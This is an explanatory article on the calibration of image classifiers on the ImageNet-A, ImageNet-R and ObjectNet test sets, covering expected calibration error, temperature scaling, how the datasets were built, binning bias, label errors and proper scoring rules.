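# Calibration of large pretrained vision models on natural adversarial and rendition images

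## What is calibration, and which images and models are in question?

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, along with a probability that the label is right, which is its confidence. When a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of where this matters. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when the network that processes its camera images has low confidence that the road is clear, and an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a doctor. These safeguards fail if the network gives a confidence of 0.99 to answers that are wrong a third of the time.

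Researchers usually train and compare image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Classifiers do well on the validation images, which are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training images. They do much worse under distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images. Three test sets from 2019 and 2020, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, showed how large the drop in accuracy can be. Since then, models with pretraining (general training before any training on the target task) on very large collections have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Higher accuracy does not by itself make their confidence on these images reliable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy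 and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

### Confidence, calibration error and temperature

A neural network classifier ends in a layer that computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, negative ones included, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

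where the sum runs over all classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are three classes, cat, lynx and fox, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 0.867. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer alone but lifts the confidence to 0.982. The order of the logits decides the label and their spread decides the confidence, so a network can be accurate and badly calibrated at once.

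In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This is called overconfidence, and the reverse is underconfidence. LeNet's confidence stayed close to its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce this quantity by moving those probabilities closer to 1. The inflated probabilities then carry over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that this causes the overconfidence.

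A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of correct answers among those with confidence p is exactly p. Researchers can't check this directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share the same value. They therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap in one bin may reflect only a few images.

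The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × absolute gap |
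|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065. Keeping the signs gives 0.025 + 0.030 − 0.010 = 0.045, which equals the average confidence over all 1,000 predictions (0.765) minus the overall accuracy (0.72). Unlike the ECE, this signed gap distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but errors in opposite directions cancel.

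Papers often give the ECE as a percentage, so 0.065 becomes 6.5%. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured values between 4% and 10% for most of their networks and datasets, and 5.48% for a 152-layer ResNet on ordinary ImageNet images. They acknowledged that the choice of bins may affect these figures. A low ECE also doesn't prove that the confidence is useful. A classifier that is right 30% of the time and assigns every image a confidence of 0.3 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

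The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. In the cat example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits into 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.867 to 0.665. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training. Guo and colleagues could do this in a fraction of a second, and temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. On their image datasets, it did better overall than methods with many more parameters. However, the method assumes that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution, which is deliberately not the case for the three hard test sets.

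### How the three test sets came about

ImageNet-A consists of natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs selected because a classifier gets them wrong. (The older kind of adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly.) In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted mistakes among these classes to be egregious, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They therefore avoided near-duplicate classes, as well as rare classes and classes that often overlap in one picture. They then downloaded large numbers of images with user-supplied labels or tags from the nature site iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

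The filter used two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network widely used at the time, both trained on ImageNet. The team fine-tuned one on the 200 classes alone and left the other unchanged, reading only the 200 relevant logits out of its 1,000. Each network classified ten crops of every image, and the team discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. Certain confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were still heavily overrepresented, so a second pass limited each confusion to 15 images. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list reviewed the shortlist by hand and kept clear, good-quality pictures that showed only one class.

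For dragonflies, the team began with 81,413 images from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of them, the cap on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The full dataset has 7,500 images. The team estimated that its own graduate students, who knew the class list well, were about 90% accurate on it.

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described recurring patterns in the failures. Networks tended to associate a wooden background with nails and snow with shovels. For pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. The filter used only ResNet-50s, but networks of other designs also did poorly on the images. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, got 2.6% of them right.

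ImageNet-R consists of renditions, depictions that are not ordinary photographs of the object. The original ImageNet instructions told annotators to accept only photos, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected the excluded kinds of images for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "sculpture". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, picked out the true matches, and graduate students checked the labels again. The team also added line drawings from an earlier dataset. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes, which the team chose partly because renditions of them are easy to find. The dataset tests a known weakness of ImageNet classifiers, their heavy reliance on natural texture, because a cartoon or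 plush toy keeps an animal's shape but loses its fur.

Models trained on all 1,000 classes need some adjustment for a set that contains only 200. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for instance, restricts predictions to those 200 classes. This affects confidence as well as accuracy, because the softmax then normalizes over 200 scores instead of 1,000.

ObjectNet instead uses new photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argued that pictures people share online show objects in typical places and from typical angles, and that classifiers exploit this. They therefore paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Workers got the name of an object, nearly always without a sample picture. Software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints, and an animated box on the phone screen showed the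 required pose. The resulting photographs include chairs lying on their backs and everyday objects in rooms where they do not belong.

The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 passed checking. Many of the rejected photographs showed a screen because the worker did not have the object. The collection covers 313 classes of household objects, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) counts 18,574 images in the shared classes, and researchers normally test ImageNet classifiers on these. One ObjectNet class can correspond to several ImageNet labels. Under the usual protocol, which *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) follows, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

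ObjectNet is meant to be hard only in certain respects. According to Barbu and colleagues, the objects are near the centre of the image and mostly unobstructed, and many of the backgrounds are fairly tidy. *Contemplating real-world object classification* argues that part of the drop in accuracy may come from other things in the picture rather than poor recognition, because Barbu's team gave the classifiers whole scenes instead of isolated objects. MIT News reported that many of the photographs come from outside the United States, where a ripe orange may be green, so geography may also contribute to the low scores. These objections affect calibration too, because a confident answer of "table" for a photograph of a teapot on a table counts as an overconfident mistake.

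### Three kinds of model

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. The first layers detect edges and bits of texture, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNeXt is a variant that splits its filters into groups. Most published convolutional models were trained only on ImageNet, but some were trained on far more images. Hendrycks and colleagues included one in their ImageNet-R work, a large ResNeXt pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

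A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which lets each patch use information from every other patch. Models with this design can be trained in different ways. DeiT, an early example, learned only from ImageNet, whose images were heavily altered during training. ViT-22B, with about 22 billion parameters, learned from labels on JFT, an internal Google collection of billions of images. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) learned from images without labels. To turn it into a classifier, researchers freeze the network and train a linear layer on top.

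Zero-shot image-text models are trained on pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) summarises the objective as a symmetric contrastive loss on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. SigLIP, a later model, replaces the softmax in this loss with a separate yes-or-no classification of each pair. To classify an image, the user writes out the class names, usually in a short phrase such as "a photo of a candle", and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called "zero-shot" because the model needs no training on the target labels.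 The similarities serve as logits, and a scale factor learned in training controls how sharply peaked the resulting probabilities are.

These kinds overlap. "Convolutional" and "transformer" describe a network's architecture, while "zero-shot image-text" describes its training data and how people use it. The image encoder in a CLIP-type model can be either convolutional or a transformer. When a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder is better calibrated than a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the comparison alone doesn't show why, because the two models differ in architecture, training data and how they produce probabilities.

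### How far accuracy has recovered

Hendrycks and colleagues found that a newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. The score is low partly because the set contains only images that other ResNet-50s got wrong. Typical classifiers reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The remedies available at the time helped little. The best of several ways of altering the training images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet with about 14 million images, gave 11.4%. Fine-tuning on four fifths of ImageNet-A brought no clear gain on the remaining fifth. Changing the architecture helped more, and the largest DeiT tested reached 28.2%.

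ImageNet-R was initially less difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on it, compared with 92.1% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the ImageNet-R score by only about one point. On ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 and found a performance drop of 40–45% compared with ImageNet.

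The large recovery came with training on billions of image-text pairs. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, introduced a family of such models and compared their results with those of earlier ones. The table below lists the paper's figures after those of three models trained only on ImageNet. The third, EVT-L, is a transformer from *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026).

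| Model | Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.2% | 36.1% | – |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet | 28.2% | – | – |
| EVT-L | ImageNet | 55.5% | 56.9% | – |
| BASIC | image-text, zero-shot | 85.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| CoCa | image-text, zero-shot | 90.2% | 96.5% | 82.7% |
| LiT-22B | image-text, zero-shot | 90.1% | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| EVA 18B+ | image-text, zero-shot | 88.9% | 95.6% | 83.6% |
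| SigLIP 2 (g-opt) | image-text, zero-shot | 90.5% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder (core G) | image-text, zero-shot | 92.6% | 96.5% | 88.2% |

The 2026 result for EVT-L shows the gain possible from better design without more data. On ImageNet-A, EVT-L is about 53 points above the ResNet-50 but about 37 points below the best image-text model. On ImageNet-R, it trails the image-text models by about 40 points. The models also differ in size and image resolution, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to training data, but no ImageNet-only model in the table comes near the others.

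Some of these scores look better than they are. The largest Perception Encoder gets 92.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately hard pictures, but only 85.4% on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. The class lists probably explain the difference. The validation set has 1,000 classes, including similar breeds of terrier, while ImageNet-A has 200 classes picked to be clearly different from one another. The same explanation probably applies to the model's 96.5% on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ObjectNet falls from 88.2% to 79.0% when the test includes all 313 classes instead of the 113 shared with ImageNet.

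Whether these test sets still count as a distribution shift also depends on what a model was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Instagram contains renditions while ImageNet excludes them, so they gave little weight to the gains of the model pretrained on Instagram. The objection is stronger for models trained on billions of web images, among which a cartoon of a lighthouse is not unusual. The training data could even include some of the test images, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both came from public websites. ObjectNet carries less of this risk because its photographs were new. Its creators also put a one-pixel red border around each image to make leaks into training sets easier to find.

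Model size matters most on ImageNet-A. The smallest Perception Encoder, whose image network has about 0.1 billion parameters, scores 88.7% on ImageNet-R and 62.4% on ImageNet-A. The middle one, with 0.3 billion parameters and larger input images, scores 95.2% and 89.0%. A small image-text model can be nearly as good as a large one on drawings and sculptures but still misclassify more than a third of the natural adversarial examples.

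How a model's answer is read out also matters. *DINOv3* reports accuracy for frozen networks with a linear layer trained on ImageNet. With this setup, the largest Perception Encoder scores 89.0% on ImageNet-A, 92.2% on ImageNet-R and 80.2% on ObjectNet, all lower than its zero-shot scores, though details of the two protocols may explain part of the difference. The DINOv3 model, trained without captions, reaches 86.9%, 91.1% and 79.0%, so high accuracy on these sets does not require image-text training. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 81.7%, 81.1% and 66.4%.

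A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be on average, because average confidence cannot exceed 100%. A model that gets 92.6% of ImageNet-A right can be overconfident by at most 7.4 percentage points, while a ResNet-50 with 2% accuracy can be overconfident by almost 98. Higher accuracy also allows more underconfidence, so the most accurate models can be underconfident by more than they can be overconfident.

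## How can a calibration score on these test sets mislead?

Accuracy limits the expected calibration error (ECE), so a model's ECE on a hard test set can fall simply because the model has become more accurate. The published scores also depend on which classes the researchers keep and how they estimate the ECE, and some of the labels are wrong.

### Accuracy drives the score

The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Write wₘ for the share of predictions in bin m. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

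ECE = Σₘ wₘ |accₘ − confₘ| ≥ |Σₘ wₘ accₘ − Σₘ wₘ confₘ| = |accuracy − average confidence|

The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it when no two bins err in opposite directions. Because accuracy and confidence can't be negative, the gap in a bin is at most their sum, so the ECE is at most average confidence plus accuracy. The ECE is therefore close to average confidence whenever accuracy is close to zero. For the ResNet-50 that gets 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, the two differ by at most 2.17 percentage points, so its ECE there measures little more than its average confidence.

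A test set built from a model's mistakes can give a high expected calibration error (ECE) even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 photographs, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 800 right. On a test set made from the 200 mistakes, the same classifier has an accuracy of zero and an ECE of 0.8. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A in much this way, keeping images that ResNet-50s misclassified, however confident the ResNet-50s were in the wrong class. A high ECE on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't prove that a ResNet-50 is badly calibrated on difficult photographs in general. The effect is probably weaker for models whose mistakes differ from a ResNet-50's, which favours newer designs in any comparison. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet were not filtered this way, but low accuracy limits the ECE there too.

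The same arithmetic can make progress look larger than it is. If an older model gave every image in a test set a confidence of 0.50 and was right on 2% of them, its ECE would be 0.48. If a newer model gave every image a confidence of 0.85 and was right on 80%, its ECE would be 0.05. Yet neither model's confidence would help a user pick out the wrong answers, because it is the same for every image. ECE does not measure how well confidence ranks errors, so that needs other measures.

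*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives another reason to expect accuracy and calibration to be correlated across models: random noise in a model's predictions makes both worse. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that better recognition makes a model's confidence more trustworthy.

A low ECE can also come from two errors that cancel. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several recent models are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the underconfidence. For example, a model with 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on ordinary images might have 72% accuracy and 72% average confidence on harder ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes the same effect and argues that such a model is not better calibrated in general.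 Its bias only offsets the effect of a particular degree of shift, so a low ECE on a hard set is stronger evidence of good calibration if the model also has a low ECE on ordinary images.

### Dropping 800 classes changes the confidence

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers usually discard the logits of the other 800 before the softmax. This divides the probability of each remaining class by P, the total probability that the full softmax gave to those 200 classes. Since P is below 1, all 200 probabilities rise.

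The following invented classifier has four classes, and the test set uses only two of them.

| Class | Logit | Softmax over four classes | Softmax over two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 3.0 | 0.474 | 0.881 |
| Siamese cat | 2.5 | 0.287 | – |
| Tabby cat | 2.0 | 0.174 | – |
| Candle | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.119 |

The classifier had split its probability among several cat classes. Removing the other cats raises its confidence in "Persian cat" from 0.474 to 0.881, though the image is the same. Confidence doesn't rise for every image. If the classifier's first choice is among the discarded classes, its answer changes, and the new answer may have a lower confidence than the old one. Accuracy cannot fall, because a correct first choice is always among the classes that remain. The ECE can rise or fall.

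If a user knows that an image belongs to one of 200 classes, the correct way to use that knowledge is to divide by P, the total probability of those classes, provided that all 1,000 probabilities were right to begin with. A low ECE on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that they were, because it concerns only the top class. Users of a deployed classifier also don't usually know that an image belongs to one of these 200 classes, so a calibration score from the 200-class version may not apply to the 1,000-class version in use.

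ECE values from two papers are comparable only if both treat the classes in the same way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* keeps only the 200 relevant logits on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R before it computes accuracy and ECE. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also uses only 200 classes. Giving a zero-shot image-text model only 200 class names has the same effect as dropping 800 logits.

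In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026, not the lead author of the 2017 calibration paper) applied the ImageNet-A rule to the 10,000 ordinary validation images of the 200 classes, using a single ResNet-50. Restricting the network's answers from all 1,000 classes to those 200 reduced the failures under this rule by about two thirds, from 6.9% of the images to 2.3%.

ObjectNet has a different problem, because several ImageNet labels can count as correct for one ObjectNet class. Suppose a model gives two accepted labels probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. Its confidence is 0.45, but its probabilities imply at least an 85% chance of being marked correct. Unless researchers add up the probabilities of equivalent labels, this scoring rule makes models look underconfident.

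### The number of bins can reverse a result

A finite test set gives only an estimate of the ECE, and two biases shift this estimate in opposite directions. Binning lowers the estimate because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.10. Narrower bins reduce this cancelling. With a single bin, the ECE is just the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

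The second bias comes from small samples and raises the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 predictions with a confidence of 0.5 and they fall in one bin, the share of correct answers will differ from 0.5 by about 0.08 on average. The ECE averages the absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each and makes this bias worse.

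Test set size therefore matters. The table below shows the approximate ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get from chance alone. The values are for bins with equal numbers of images and confidence close to 0.5 on every image, where chance has the largest effect.

| Test set | Images | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
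| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet validation, 40,000 images | 40,000 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Real models spread their confidence more widely, so the bias in their calibration estimates is smaller. But a difference of one or two points between models on ImageNet-A may still mean little when the estimate uses 100 bins.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* derives the second bias for a version of the ECE that squares the gap in each bin, which makes the algebra easier. Let C be the confidence of a prediction, and let A be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a bin with nᵢ predictions, the expected value of the measured squared gap is

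(confᵢ − accᵢ)² + Var(C − A) / nᵢ

Here confᵢ and accᵢ are the true averages for the bin. The first term is the quantity of interest and the second is the bias. Weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions, adding up the bins and expanding the variance gives a total bias of

(1/n) Σᵢ [αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(1 − 2δᵢ) + Var(C)ᵢ]

In this formula, αᵢ is the accuracy in bin i, and δᵢ is the average confidence of the right answers in the bin minus that of the wrong ones. (The paper's lemma prints 1 − δᵢ, but its own derivation leads to 1 − 2δᵢ.)

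This bias depends on accuracy because the product αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) is largest when half the answers in a bin are right and is zero when all or none are. A model with about 50% accuracy therefore has the most bias, while a model that is nearly always right, or a ResNet-50 that is nearly always wrong on ImageNet-A, has little. The sum also has one term for each bin while n stays fixed, so going from 15 bins to 100 makes the bias several times larger.

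The number of bins reversed a conclusion about BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. The study compared BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining, all fine-tuned and tested on ordinary ImageNet. After temperature scaling, ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error, but the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Above 50% accuracy, extra bins add more bias to the ECE of less accurate models, which makes the more accurate ones look better calibrated by comparison. The study used 40,000 test images. ImageNet-A has less than a fifth as many, so the same number of bins produces more than five times the bias in the squared measure.

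No single number of bins is right for every test set. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared binned estimates with the known true calibration error of simulated data. For each sample size, one number of bins gave the least bias, and that number grew with the sample size. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* uses 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Hekler and colleagues use 15 such bins. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, also use 15 bins on ImageNet-R. Where researchers place the bin boundaries may matter less than how many bins they use. On ordinary ImageNet images, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports similar values for bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions.

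Hendrycks and colleagues report an ℓ2 calibration error on ImageNet-A rather than the expected calibration error (ECE). The ℓ2 error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its values shouldn't be compared directly with ECE values.

Comparing accuracy and ECE together is a partial remedy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that changing the bins often changed how models ranked by ECE alone, but rarely changed which models were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated.

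### Some of the labels are wrong

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as a mistake, and the more confident the model was, the more overconfident it looks. A model that names the right object in every picture with a confidence of 1 gets an accuracy of 94% and an ECE of 0.06 if 6% of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels can also hide underconfidence. A model that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 88% is underconfident by 7 points, but if 7% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy drops to about 88% and the gap disappears.

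Test sets made from classifiers' failures are especially likely to contain wrong labels, because a correct prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo measured this effect on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, which two teams have relabelled. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the test got wrong.

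*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the newer relabelling, also estimates how many labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues took the images for which two models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, chose the same class. On ordinary images from the ImageNet-A classes, this shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNet-A, it differed from the official label for 14.80% of 3,541 images. They attributed the difference between the two rates to wrong labels, which gives an estimate of 433 mislabelled images.

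| Test set | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |

These figures are minimums only if the two models make shared mistakes as often on the hard sets as on ordinary images. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because they mislead classifiers. Some of the 433 labels may be right and both models wrong.

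Guo had one person check the labels of 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing any model's answers. The annotator marked 60 images as unclear and judged 10% of the other 140 labels to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. The true rate across all 200 images could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the unclear images have wrong labels. The annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test, and correcting for this raises the 10% to 14%. Two AI models that Guo used as judges found only 4.0% of the labels in a larger sample to be wrong, and they agreed with the annotator on only one error.

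ImageNet-A's label error rate of ten per cent is no higher than the rate for ImageNet as a whole. This is surprising, because applying a version of the ImageNet-A filter to ordinary images raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24.1%. The graduate students who reviewed ImageNet-A by hand probably removed many of the mislabelled images that the filter had selected.

Even a label error rate of this size matters for the best models, though it hardly matters for a ResNet-50 with 2% accuracy. The largest Perception Encoder scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, so only 7.4% of its answers count as mistakes. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a model that always named the true object would normally score about 90%. The Perception Encoder scores higher, so either the real rate is closer to the lower end of the interval or the model sometimes agrees with a wrong label. In both cases, wrong labels could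 account for much of its measured error, and so for much of any overconfidence.

ObjectNet's labels are harder to judge, because they record what the worker set out to photograph. Guo's annotator called 66% of the labels wrong in a sample of ObjectNet images from ImageNet-Hard. That benchmark consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, so the figure isn't an estimate for ObjectNet as a whole. Some of the "wrong" labels may also be correct, but for objects that are unrecognisable in the photograph.

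Ambiguous classes seem to be a smaller problem on ImageNet-A. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of 962 models by type. Overlapping class definitions, such as "tusker" and "African elephant", explained up to 8.5% of a model's errors on ordinary ImageNet but less than 0.8% on ImageNet-A. However, they did not check ImageNet-A for pictures that show several classes, relying instead on the dataset's design, which calls for one class per picture.

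### What log-likelihood and the Brier score add

Some studies also report the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the true class and the Brier score, both of which are better when lower. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, then averages these sums over all images.

The NLL and Brier score don't need bins, so they avoid the two estimation biases described above. They are also proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that the ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A classifier that is right on 30% of images and gives every image a confidence of 0.3 has an ECE of zero but a poor NLL and Brier score.

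The drawback is that both scores reward accuracy along with calibration. A simplified Brier score that looks only at the top answer makes this visible. It is the average of (C − A)², with C and A as before. If π(C) is the true accuracy of predictions with confidence C, then

average of (C − A)² = average of (C − π(C))² + average of π(C)(1 − π(C))

The first term on the right measures miscalibration. The second depends on how often the model is right and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and its confidence is always 0.99. It is overconfident by 9 points but scores 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.098, which is much better. On a test set where accuracy ranges from 2% to over 90%, the second term can easily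 outweigh the first.

The NLL is also very sensitive to wrong labels. If a model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to an incorrect label, that image adds 9.2 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.1 for a correct label with a probability of 0.9. A few mislabelled images can therefore make a confident and accurate model look worse than a less confident one. The Brier score is less sensitive because no image can add more than 2. Dropping 800 logits also lowers the NLL for every image, because the probability of the true class always rises.

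*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tries to remove the effect of accuracy from NLL and Brier scores with a regression. For each test set, it fits a straight line that predicts a model's score from its classification error, and examines the residuals, the distances from that line. A model below the line scores better than its accuracy predicts. The differences between model families were largely the same as with the ECE, so they are less likely to have come from binning. But the line depends on which models are compared, and a straight line may not fit the whole range of accuracies. A model can also fall below the line because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, even if it is no better calibrated than the others.

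## Did calibration improve as accuracy returned?

Calibration mostly improved. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the models that regained accuracy also tended to have lower calibration errors than earlier models. Part of that improvement follows from the higher accuracy, and the main comparisons leave out ObjectNet. Still, research up to 2019 had suggested the opposite trend.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues concluded that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of ten years earlier, and that larger networks tended to be worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* quotes their remark that miscalibration grew "even as classification error is reduced". *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) still listed depth and width among the causes of miscalibration, but added that pretraining might help by reducing overfitting to small datasets.

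Distribution shift seemed to worsen calibration further. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods for improving calibration. They found that accuracy and calibration generally declined under shift, and that a method that helped on ordinary images didn't necessarily help on shifted ones. Regaining accuracy on the hard test sets took larger networks, so these two findings together gave reason to expect very confident mistakes there.

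### The first measurements on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration in the paper that introduced ImageNet-A. One of their examples is a photograph of a candle that a ResNet-50 labelled a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. Their main measure was the ℓ2 calibration error, also called the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (accₘ − confₘ)² )

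The symbols are the same as for the ECE. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. If bins with 50%, 30% and 20% of the predictions have gaps of 5, 10 and 5 points, the ECE is 6.5 points and the RMS error is 6.9.

They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier answers only the 10% of images it is most confident about, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. Plotting its accuracy against the share of images answered gives a curve, and the area under it is the AURRA (area under the response rate accuracy curve). If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat and the AURRA equals the ordinary accuracy.

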